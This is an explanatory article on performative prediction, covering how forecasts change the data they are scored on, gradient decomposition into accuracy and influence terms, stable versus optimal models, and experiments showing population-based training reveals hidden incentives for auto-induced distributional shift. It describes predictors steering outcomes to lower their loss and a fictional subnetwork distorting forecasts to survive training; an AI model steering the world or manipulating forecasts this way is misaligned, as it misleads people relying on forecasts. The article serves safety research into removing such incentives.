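# Why training a predictor for accuracy can reward influencing its data, and training objectives that remove the reward

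## How a prediction can change the data it is scored on

A predictor is a system that takes a question and returns a forecast, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or the price at which a house will sell. Developers who use machine learning train predictors to make forecasts that are as close as possible to recorded outcomes. Usually a predictor can get closer only by forecasting better. But when people act on the forecasts, the forecasts can also change the outcomes, or the later data, in ways that make prediction easier. AI safety researchers debate whether training for accuracy alone could produce a system that steers the world towards outcomes that are easiest to predict, and several have proposed training methods meant to remove any reward for doing so.

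### Loss, gradient descent and the assumption of fixed data

During training, the loss measures how wrong a forecast was. For a forecast probability p, a common choice is the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. A 0.7 forecast of rain has a loss of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not. If the true chance of rain is q, the average loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. Squared error is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. This calculation assumes that the forecast cannot affect q.

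Most modern predictors are neural networks, calculations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Gradient descent, the usual way to set them, computes whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss on a batch of examples. It then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on the next batch.

The standard theory of this procedure assumes that the examples are "independent and identically distributed", meaning that they all come from the same source and none depends on another or on the model's earlier outputs. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on forecasts that affect their targets, calls this the assumption of an "immutable data-generating process". The assumption suits a network that trains on an archive of old weather records, because the records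 stay the same whatever the network outputs, but it is much less suitable for a model that a company releases to users and retrains on what they do next.

Economists studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if p = R(p), in which case it is called a self-consistent prediction, or fixed point. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal line y = p at least once, so at least one such forecast exists.

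There may be several fixed points, however, and accuracy can favour a bad one. Suppose a town follows a published probability that its bank will run out of cash this week. At 30%, a few nervous depositors withdraw their money, and the bank fails in 30 such weeks out of 100. At 95%, the forecast sets off a run, and the bank fails in 95 weeks out of 100. Both forecasts match the frequencies they cause. Yet the average squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the 30% forecast and only 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the 95% forecast, because a nearly certain outcome varies less. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

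Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two routes to a low loss with a simple identity. Let φ be the model now in use and θ its proposed replacement, and let D(φ) and D(θ) be the data that arise while each is in use. The average loss of θ after deployment is then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The term before the brackets measures how well the new model fits the current data, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call improvement in this term learning. The bracketed term measures how much deployment lowers the model's loss by shifting the data, which they call steering. In the bank example, a new model that always announces 95% would have an average loss of about 0.63 on records from the 30% weeks. Steering reduces that loss by 0.585, to 0.0475. A developer who tested the model only on the old records would reject it, while one who measured its error after deployment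 would prefer it to the model it replaced.

### Four channels of influence

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. This can happen in at least four ways.

Most obviously, a prediction can change the outcome it forecasts. A video service that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it. Zillow, an American property site, publishes an automatic home valuation called the Zestimate and occasionally revises its algorithm, which abruptly changes the valuations of most homes. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, used three such revisions in 2019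 to separate the valuation's effect from other influences on a home's price. In their data from Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, a 1% higher valuation before listing raised the asking price by 0.733% on average. For a given asking price, a 1% higher valuation then raised the sale price by 0.081%.

Zillow also uses those asking and sale prices in later valuations of the same house and comparable homes nearby, so an error in one valuation can return as apparent evidence for the next. Such a feedback loop does not have to amplify errors, and in this market they die out. Fu and colleagues simulated the loop and found that disturbances shrink at each stage, because each change causes a less than one-for-one change in the next stage and because the algorithm averages over many homes. Local price disturbances at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic likewise faded within a few months.

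A system can also change which people or cases it makes predictions about next, without changing anybody's behaviour. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts readers with extreme views and alienates moderate ones. If the readers who stay are easier to predict, the accuracy of a system that forecasts clicks will rise, even though it is no better at forecasting any particular reader's clicks.

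The remaining channel is computing power. Developers often train many versions of a model at once. In population-based training, which Krueger and colleagues studied, the procedure regularly overwrites the worst-scoring fifth of the versions with copies from the best-scoring fifth, and the copies take over the computing power that the weaker versions were using. A version whose outputs happened to make its own upcoming data easier to predict would score well, so its copies would use more of the computing power. This example is narrow because the total computing power stays the same and a fixed rule divides it, but the computing power behind later predictions does depend on earlier ones.

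None of this influence is harmful in itself. When a collision alarm works well, the driver brakes and the predicted collision doesn't happen. Influence becomes a problem when a system uses it to lower its loss, but its designers wanted the system to do so by forecasting better.

### Incentive, training signal and behaviour

A predictor that could lower its loss by influencing the world will not necessarily try to do so. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive being *present*, being *revealed* to the learner, and being *pursued* by it.

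Whether the incentive exists depends only on the task. On a news site, for example, driving some readers away would lower the loss if those readers are harder to predict than the rest, regardless of the training method.

Whether training gives any signal towards driving users away depends on the method. A training signal is anything in training that favours one version of the predictor over another. Suppose the developers use myopic training, which credits each recommendation only for the click that immediately follows. The recommendation then gets no credit for changing next month's audience, and the incentive stays hidden. Now suppose the company also runs several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the lowest error. The change in audience affects that comparison, even though nobody has altered the loss. This is an example of what researchers call an outer loop, a process that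 chooses among trained models or settings by how they performed over time.

Only observing a trained model can settle what it actually does, because its behaviour may not match its incentives. A network may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it is too small, because it has seen too little data, or because another way of lowering the loss was easier to find. Krueger and colleagues also point out that removing an incentive for a behaviour is different from prohibiting the behaviour, so a network with no incentive to drive readers away may still do so by accident. Conceivably, a network could also acquire goals for reasons unconnected with any signal towards influence, and then choose its outputs for their effects on the world. This literature calls choosing outputs in that way "agentic behaviour", and the possibility that it arises like this needs a separate argument.

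### From oracles to the Predict-O-Matic

The worry about predictors grew out of an older discussion of "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle's answers affect the world, even though it looks safer than a machine that acts directly. Krueger and colleagues cite Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) for the example of a system that drives up the value of an asset it holds by publicly predicting the rise. The system in this example already has a goal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes the oracle literature in general as an attempt to contain "a fully-formed superintelligence".

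In the 2019 short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", AI alignment researcher Abram Demski describes a forecasting machine that is ostensibly designed only for accuracy but still ends up interfering with the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, a later post on the story, separates several mechanisms that the story combines. One is the self-fulfilling forecast, where stocks rise because the machine predicts that they will. Another is a drift towards a more predictable world, which the story illustrates with Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face for ever, "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". A prediction market, where people bet on events, can instead reward disorder, since anyone able to cause a surprise can bet on it beforehand. For example, an executive could bet against a company and then ruin it.

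One part of the network in the story thinks strategically. In the story, it is told, "You generate useful information, and therefore, the learning algorithm keeps you around." This part distorts some forecasts for purposes of its own, and survives training because its contribution to accuracy outweighs the distortion. Its manipulations raise the loss a little, whereas influence in the reliable dystopia lowers it, so a method that removed every reward for influence might not fix this problem. The story is a thought experiment, not evidence that training produces such a part.

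Bengio and colleagues warn that a capable system trained to minimise prediction error "might learn to influence the world it is meant to model". They link this risk to choosing among saved versions of a model, or among its outputs, by the error measured after deployment. They forbid this practice when training their own design, Scientist AI.

### Forecasts that altered events

The post on Demski's story also collects real cases, some of them speculative. In the summer of 2014, one projection estimated that there would be up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 without further intervention. The actual number was far lower, perhaps partly because of the projection itself, which observers later credited with prompting the international response.

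Better-documented examples come from prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event occurs. A contract's price serves as a forecast of the event's probability. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, closed an earnings call by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), the words were part of an $84,000 market on what speakers would say during the call.

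Someone may have tampered with the measurement of an outcome in Paris. A trader on the Polymarket exchange staked $119 on the city's temperature passing the equivalent of 64°F on 15 April 2026, and made a profit of $21,398 when a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded a sudden spike. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that no other station in the area recorded the spike, and the French weather service filed a complaint with the police about possible tampering. If somebody did warm the sensor, they changed the temperature record without changing the weather. Bets pay out on the record, and a predictor's loss also depends on it.

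The most thorough evidence comes from a contract that Polymarket launched on 12 February 2026, which paid $1 if Bitcoin's price was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Anyone holding the contract could try to influence the result by trading Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for this on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the launch, net order flow in the final ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the contract was near even odds, where a small push could decide it. Prices then partly reversed within ten seconds, which would not have happened if the orders had reflected real news.

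Dai and colleagues classed the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. Sides that the market had rated at 90% or more just before the close normally lost 1% of the time. In the manipulated windows, when the late trading ran against them, they lost 34% of the time. A group of 821 accounts made $8.2 million in these windows and broke even in the others. The evidence of intent is indirect, because the study identifies manipulators by their profits. Hedging, the obvious innocent explanation, fits badly because the seller of a nearly decided contract has almost nothing left to hedge.

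In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, soon taken over the final 60 seconds, so that a ten-second push counted for a sixth as much. The late surges largely disappeared. Dai and colleagues' method identifies 921 accounts that made $7.4 million in manipulated windows during the 79 days before the change. Over an equally long period afterwards, the same accounts made $8,000. The new settlement rule removed most of what these traders could gain by moving the price, without changing what they wanted or forbidding them to trade in Bitcoin. The proposals for training predictors try to do roughly the same thing through the loss. The comparison is limited because the traders already wanted money and could plan how to make it, whereas a network in training is changed only by gradient descent. Whether gradient descent would ever lead the network to influence the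 outcome it predicts depends on which effects of a forecast are included in the gradient calculation.

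## What the gradient counts and what it leaves out

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast q of the probability that a concert will sell out. Readers hurry to buy tickets when the forecast is high, so the concert sells out with probability 0.3 + 0.5q. This means the concert has a 30% chance of selling out if the forecast is 0, and every ten percentage points added to the forecast raise that chance by five points.

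The only self-consistent forecast is q = 0.6, which makes the probability of a sellout 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Concerts then sell out as often as the newspaper announces, and the expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the newspaper announces 1 instead, concerts sell out only 80% of the time. That forecast is 20 percentage points too high, but the expected squared error falls to 0.20.

Let r be the actual probability of selling out. The expected squared error equals (q − r)² + r(1 − r), where the first term measures how far the forecast is from r and the second measures how uncertain the outcome is. Announcing 1 adds 0.04 to the first term but reduces the second by 0.08. Gradient descent could therefore lower this forecaster's loss while making its forecasts less accurate. Whether it does depends on how the training procedure computes the gradient.

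### Splitting the gradient in two

If r is held fixed, the expected loss is r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q², and its derivative with respect to q is 2(q − r). Substituting r = 0.3 + 0.5q gives the accuracy term, q − 0.6. This term is negative when q is below 0.6 and positive when q is above it, so a training procedure that uses only this term moves the forecast to 0.6 from either side.

But raising q also raises r, at a rate of 0.5. Raising r on its own changes the expected loss at a rate of (1 − q)² − q², or 1 − 2q. The influence term is the product of these two rates, 0.5(1 − 2q). It changes sign at q = 0.5, because making an event more likely lowers a forecaster's expected loss if they called it likely and raises it if they called it unlikely.

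The two terms add up to −0.1 whatever the forecast:

| Forecast q | Chance of selling out | Accuracy term | Influence term | Full gradient | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.6 | +0.5 | −0.1 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.20 |

A negative gradient means that raising the forecast lowers the loss, so a procedure that follows the full gradient raises the forecast until it reaches 1.

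The same split works for a model with any number of parameters. Let θ be the parameters, ℓ(z; θ) the loss on an example z, and p(z; θ) the probability of meeting that example once the model is in use. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, write the gradient of the expected loss as a sum of two averages over the examples that the model meets:

gradient = average of ∇ℓ(z; θ) + average of ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p(z; θ).

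The first average measures how the loss on each example would change if the data stayed fixed, and the second measures how the frequency of the examples would change if the loss on each one stayed fixed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's split between learning and steering separates the same two effects when one model fully replaces another, whereas the gradient separates them for a very small step.

The influence term also covers changes in the makeup of the audience, as when the news site loses its erratic readers. If the expected loss is 0.25 for erratic readers and 0.09 for predictable ones, and a fraction w of the audience is erratic, the average loss is 0.09 + 0.16w. This average falls as erratic readers leave, even if every forecast is already as good as it can be and the accuracy term is zero.

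### Why training on records follows only the accuracy term

Suppose the newspaper publishes 0.9, waits for the result and then trains its model on it. The training program receives a 1 if the concert sold out and a 0 if it did not. It uses that number as a constant and has no formula connecting the result to the forecast, even though the forecast helped cause the result.

At q = 0.9 the loss has a slope of −0.2 if the concert sold out and 1.8 if it did not. After a forecast of 0.9 the concert sells out 75% of the time, so the average slope is 0.75 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.3, which equals the accuracy term, 0.9 − 0.6. At q = 0.6 the slopes are −0.8 and 1.2, and the concert sells out 60% of the time, so the average slope is zero. The readers' reaction determines how often each result occurs, but the program never computes how a different forecast would have changed those frequencies.

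Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe the difference as the order of averaging and taking the gradient. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each observed outcome and then averages the gradients. Averaging the loss first, including how that average depends on the forecast, and then taking the gradient would bring back the influence term. They write the ordinary procedure with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as fixed when computing the gradient. Common machine learning libraries have such a command, but training on recorded outcomes has the same effect without it. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for smooth scoring rules that penalise every error, the average update is zero only at self-consistent forecasts. Their result covers squared error and the logarithmic score,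 which developers use to train language models.

The forecast can still change the outcome and do harm. Publishing a forecast of 0.6 doubles the concert's chance of selling out compared with a forecast of 0, but the training procedure gives the model no credit for that effect. Oesterheld and colleagues also caution that learning may fail to converge, and that a model trained with the right incentives may still pursue a different objective on new questions.

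### Stable and optimal models

The forecasts 0.6 and 1 illustrate a distinction that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) drew in the paper that founded research on performative prediction. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that arise while the first is in use. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is scored on the data that arise from its own use. The forecast 0.6 is stable because concerts then sell out 60% of the time, so no other number fits the records better. The forecast 1 is optimal but not stable, because 0.8 fits the records it produces better.

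That kind of revision is what companies do when they retrain a model on fresh data. If the newspaper starts at 0 and always publishes the frequency it observed last time, its forecasts run 0, 0.3, 0.45, 0.525, 0.5625 and so on, halving the distance to 0.6 each time. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues found a general condition under which repeated retraining converges like this. It uses three numbers:

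- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss, which must be positive.
- β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point, and each round leaves at most εβ/γ of the remaining distance to that model. In the concert example, ε is 0.5 and γ and β are both 2, so the condition holds and each round leaves at most half the distance.

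Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any of these assumptions is false. If the concert sold out with probability 1 − q, because readers stayed away from shows they expected to be crowded, retraining from 0.2 would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 for ever. A forecast of 0.5 would be stable, but retraining would never reach it. Using older records can help here, because half the concerts sell out when the results from the two forecasts are pooled. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one.

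Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose a school gives extra help to every pupil whose forecast chance of failing is at least 50%, and that everyone who gets help passes and everyone else fails. If the model forecasts failure, the pupils get help and pass, so retraining lowers the forecast chance of failing to 0%. The next pupils get no help and fail, so retraining raises it to 100%, and the cycle repeats. The old argument that a self-consistent forecast must exist does not apply, because it requires outcomes to change continuously with the forecast, and here they jump at 50%.

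### Recent results on retraining

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the limit on sensitivity matters for other methods as well as retraining. Just above εβ/γ = 1, finding even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, a problem for which computer scientists expect no efficient method. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly, as in the concert example. The difficulty comes from having many interacting parameters. With one forecast and a continuous response, trying values and narrowing the interval would be enough to find a stable forecast.

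The obstacle can be avoided by using a random mixture of models instead of a single one. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) studied learning methods with "no regret", meaning that their average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight on the same data. They proved that choosing at random among the successive models of any such method gives a stable mixture, without assuming anything about how people respond. In the school example, gradient descent with small steps keeps the forecast near 0.5. About half the pupils then fail, and no fixed forecast would have done much better on those results. The comparison in hindsight uses the results that occurred, not the ones another forecast would have caused, so it leaves out influence just as the accuracy term does.

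*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies the case where the average outcome is a fixed signal plus a feedback coefficient times the forecast, which includes the concert example. For squared error, plain retraining converges if and only if the coefficient lies between −1 and 1. A penalty on large forecasts makes retraining converge under stronger feedback too, but changes the forecast it settles on. With a penalty of 0.5q², for example, the newspaper would settle on a forecast of 30%, and the concert would sell out 45% of the time.

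Hardt also showed that two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate the feedback coefficient. The newspaper's first two revisions were 0.3 and 0.15, so the coefficient is their ratio, 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. The newspaper could then skip the remaining rounds and calculate the stable forecast directly as 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The coefficient is also the only unknown in the influence term, so records from ordinary retraining can contain all the information needed to steer the outcome, even though ordinary retraining never uses it that way.

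### How far apart stable and optimal models can be

When responses are weak, a stable model is close to an optimal one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much the loss can change with the data. For the newspaper, this bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. Halving the readers' response to 0.25 would halve the bound.

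When outcomes respond more strongly to forecasts, the stable model can have the highest loss of any model. If the concert sold out with probability 0.15 + 0.7q, retraining would still converge, but to 0.5, where the expected loss is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. Announcing either 0 or 1 would give an expected loss of only 0.15. The full gradient is zero at 0.5 and moves any other forecast towards the nearer extreme. Perdomo proved that this can happen even to a forecaster who passes every statistical test of calibration, which is whether events occur as often as forecast.

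Researchers disagree about whether to aim for stability or for low loss after deployment. Many in machine learning regard stability as second best. Izzo and colleagues argue that pursuing it "misses the primary objective of model training", which is to achieve that low loss, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) develops methods to minimise the loss directly. Oesterheld and colleagues, who write about AI safety, prefer stable forecasts because they are honest and because the procedure doesn't select them for their effect on the world.

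Much of this disagreement is about what the loss measures. If a bank's loss is the money it loses on bad loans, the bank may reasonably want a lending rule that changes how borrowers behave. But if the loss measures only prediction error, the fall from 0.24 to 0.20 does not help a reader who relies on the forecast, because a "certain" sell-out fails to happen one time in five. Stability is still a modest standard, since a self-consistent forecast can be harmful, as in the bank run.

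A stable model is also easier for a developer to recognise than an optimal one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking stability takes only the data the model itself produces, while checking optimality means comparing the model with every alternative on the data each alternative would produce. The newspaper can confirm that 0.6 is stable without publishing any other forecast. To learn that 1 has a lower loss, it has to publish other forecasts or work out how readers would respond to them.

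### Procedures that restore the influence term

The most familiar way to restore the influence term is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different outputs and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Suppose the newspaper publishes its model's forecasts, which are sometimes 0.5 and sometimes 0.7, and the reward is the negative of the squared error. The average losses are 0.25 and 0.23, so training shifts the forecasts towards 0.7, and later comparisons shift them further. This works without an explanation of why higher forecasts score better. But individual losses at 0.7 vary so much that it would take several hundred concerts to distinguish the 0.02 difference from chance.

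Oesterheld and colleagues describe two versions of this. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probability of each output according to its reward, while other methods estimate the average score of every possible forecast and choose the best. Both lead to the performative optimum if they work as intended. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites policy-gradient-style algorithms from 2025 that converge to optimal behaviour when the environment reacts to the deployed system.

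The influence term enters the gradient when the outcome can respond to a forecast before that forecast is scored, whether or not the developer calls the method reinforcement learning. If the model were rewarded for forecasting old concerts, with results already in the archive, its forecasts could not change those results and the term would stay out. Developers can also keep it out on live events by publishing one sampled forecast and scoring a second, independently sampled one against the result. The second forecast did not affect the result, so it gets no credit for steering. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest this kind of decoupling, which comes from earlier work on reinforcement learning, for cases where the score has no usable gradient.

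Other methods deliberately estimate the full gradient. Izzo and colleagues' algorithm assumes a general form for the data, such as a bell curve whose centre moves with the model, and estimates how fast the centre moves by comparing past deployments. In the concert example, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 would lead to sell-out rates of 55% and 60%, which gives a slope of 0.5 and an influence term of −0.1 at 0.6. The algorithm adds this term to the ordinary gradient. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) and *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) also estimate the two terms separately, with different assumptions about how the data shift.

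If the assumed form is wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (Du, Xie and Dong, 2026) avoids the assumption by deploying slightly altered models and measuring what changes. Its method calculates the accuracy term from existing data, uses the extra deployments only for the influence term, and accepts a step only if the loss falls about as much as expected. In the paper's experiments, methods with an assumed form needed less data when the assumption was right, but this method continued to work when no simple form fitted.

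Du and colleagues' method alters each parameter in turn, so a model with a million parameters would need about a million trial deployments for a single update. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) calls computing the full gradient "rarely feasible" and instead uses methods that need only the measured loss. A developer is unlikely to run such a procedure on a large neural network by accident. But size matters less if people respond only to the published number. A network with billions of parameters could produce the newspaper's forecast, and the developer would still need to measure only the slope of 0.5.

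Finally, a developer can learn a model of how the world responds to forecasts and plan with it. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that anyone who can simulate the response accurately can train a nearly optimal predictor without interacting with the real world. The newspaper could fit the line 0.3 + 0.5q to its old records and then search for the forecast with the lowest simulated loss, which is a forecast of 1. If it trained a network through the simulator by gradient descent, the gradient would automatically include the influence term, because the program would calculate the result from the forecast instead of treating it as a recorded constant.

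Planning can also take place after training. A predictor that accurately learned how readers respond would have the information needed to find the same answer, even if its training followed only the accuracy term. If something then searched its possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, the predictor would steer the outcome. Ordinary gradient descent on records does not perform that search, but an outer loop may perform a version of it even if the developer doesn't intend it.

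## How selection between models can bring the incentive back

Suppose the newspaper has two versions of its forecaster, one that always announces 0.6 and one that always announces 1. It publishes each version's forecasts for a season and keeps the version with the lower average loss. If readers respond to the forecasts as before, the average losses are 0.24 and 0.20, so the newspaper keeps the second version. Gradient descent on the recorded results would have moved that version towards 0.6. The comparison favours it because each version's loss is measured on concerts that its own forecasts affected.

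In a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues pointed out that an outer loop could create this kind of incentive during training. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues published a fuller study that tested the idea in three simulated environments.

A learner may not pursue an incentive even when training reveals it, so its behaviour in a complicated task cannot show whether the incentive was hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. A learner passes if it performs the task as intended and does not use the other way of getting a better score.

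### A prediction that makes later data less noisy

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two numbers, A and B, in every round. Both are zero on average, so the best prediction for each is 0. B always has a variance of 1. A is exactly 0 if the learner's previous prediction for B was above 0.5, and noisy otherwise.

Suppose A's variance, when it is noisy, is also 1. A learner that always predicts 0 for both numbers has a total average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. If it predicts 0.6 for B instead, its error on B rises by 0.36 but its error on A falls to 0. The total falls to 1.36, so the learner has an incentive to make the worse prediction for B.

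Gradient descent treats each round's numbers as fixed. At a prediction of 0.6, the average slope of the loss on B is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which pushes the prediction back towards 0. Even a gradient that took the next round into account would not reflect the benefit, because raising the prediction slightly changes nothing unless it crosses 0.5. As expected, learners trained by gradient descent alone almost never failed the test.

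Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training as an outer loop. After a set number of training steps, called the interval, it copied the best-scoring learners over the worst-scoring ones. It also randomly changed settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each gradient step. Each learner's score was its loss on only the last step of the interval.

Suppose one learner predicts 0 for B and another has drifted up to 0.6 because of random variation in B. Gradient descent starts to move the 0.6 back towards 0, but the outer loop compares the two learners before it gets there. The learner at 0.6 has already removed the noise from its own A, so its average loss is 1.36, against 2 for the other. The outer loop is therefore likely to copy it over the other learner, including the prediction of 0.6. Because the outer loop uses only the loss, a reduction that comes from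 less noisy data counts as much as an equal reduction from better prediction.

With this outer loop, learners in large populations often failed. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that benefits from influencing its data, and the outer loop then copies that learner. Shorter intervals between outer-loop steps also led to more failures, because the outer loop acted more often and gradient descent had fewer steps to undo its effect.

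Population-based training is an unusually strong outer loop because it copies the parameters themselves, many times in a single run. A procedure that chose just the learning rate could favour influence only indirectly, through the parameters that learning rate tended to produce.

### A game against one's past self

The other unit test uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always gains by "defecting" but both do better if both "cooperate". Here the learner's opponent is its own choice from the previous round, which gives these rewards:

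| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates.

The learner has a single parameter, which sets its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, and gave no credit for later rewards. A myopic learner should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it gives up reward now to improve the conditions of the next round. As with the newspaper's two-term gradient, the immediate and later effects have opposite signs, and myopic training uses only the immediate one.

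REINFORCE on its own almost always passed. With population-based training, learners again often failed when populations were large and intervals were short. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. They reported curves of average behaviour, not counts of failed runs.

Failures occurred even with an interval of one step, when the outer loop's score covered only a single round. A learner that cooperates in that round probably cooperated in the previous one too, so its score includes the benefit of the earlier cooperation. The outer loop can therefore favor cooperation even though its score seems as short-sighted as the training inside the loop.

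Krueger and colleagues illustrate this, leaving out gradient descent, with five learners that all cooperate and score 0. If one switches to defecting, it scores 0.5, and the outer loop replaces a cooperator with a copy of it. In the next round the copy scores 0.5, because its game still records the replaced learner's cooperation, but the original defector scores −0.5. A round later both defectors score −0.5 and the three remaining cooperators still score 0, so the outer loop begins to replace the defectors with copies of the cooperators.

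To check whether a longer time horizon could also cause failures, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the interval. This loop produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. Shortening the interval removed the problem for this outer loop but made it worse for population-based training, so it does not reliably make an outer loop safe.

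### A failure without an outer loop

Q-learning, another reinforcement learning method, sometimes failed without any outer loop. In this experiment, the learner kept an average of the rewards that followed each choice. It usually made the choice with the higher average and chose at random 10% of the time. It too gave no weight to future rewards.

If the previous choice were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the learner would defect. But the learner tends to repeat its previous choice, so its average for each choice comes mostly from rounds that followed the same choice. During a run of cooperation, an occasional random defection earns 0.5 and raises the average for defecting. If the learner then switches to defecting, it soon earns −0.5 every round, until the average for defecting falls below the average for cooperating and the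 learner switches back.

In 10 of 30 runs the learner cooperated most of the time, with both averages near −0.07. The failure persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. It appeared only when they gave the learner an initial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its first "previous choice" to cooperation. Otherwise the learner always learned to defect.

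Any method that estimates the average score of each possible forecast can credit a forecast for favourable conditions that earlier forecasts created, even if the method's designers intended to count only immediate results.

### The simulated news recommender

The third environment, which was closer to a commercial system, had ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which type of article a visitor would click, and the site used those predictions to choose its top article. Showing an article to one type of reader always increased that type's interest in similar articles. It also made those readers more likely to return if the article interested them, and less likely if they disliked it.

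Krueger and colleagues trained 20 networks at a time, with and without population-based training, and repeated the comparison 20 times from matched starting points. Every ten steps, population-based training replaced the least accurate networks with copies of the most accurate ones. It did not adjust any settings, so any difference came from the copying.

Population-based training made the networks accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and made the interests change more overall. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps.

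Some change is certain to occur in this environment whatever the training method, so the narrowing alone is not evidence of an incentive. A more accurate recommender might also change its audience faster because it shows people more of what they like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared networks at the same level of accuracy. Networks trained with the outer loop had changed the audience and its interests more than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below 60%. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly capable networks could exploit the incentive.

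The results held for other versions of the environment as long as the initial audience was roughly evenly mixed and its membership changed faster than its interests. Krueger and colleagues call the environment "an extremely crude representation of reality", and it can't show how large the effect would be on a real news site.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they called context swapping. They ran several copies of the environment and moved every learner to a different copy after each step. With N learners and N copies, learner i occupies copy (i + t) mod N at step t, so it returns to the same copy only after N steps. If the outer loop acts before then, no learner can benefit from a change it made earlier in the interval.

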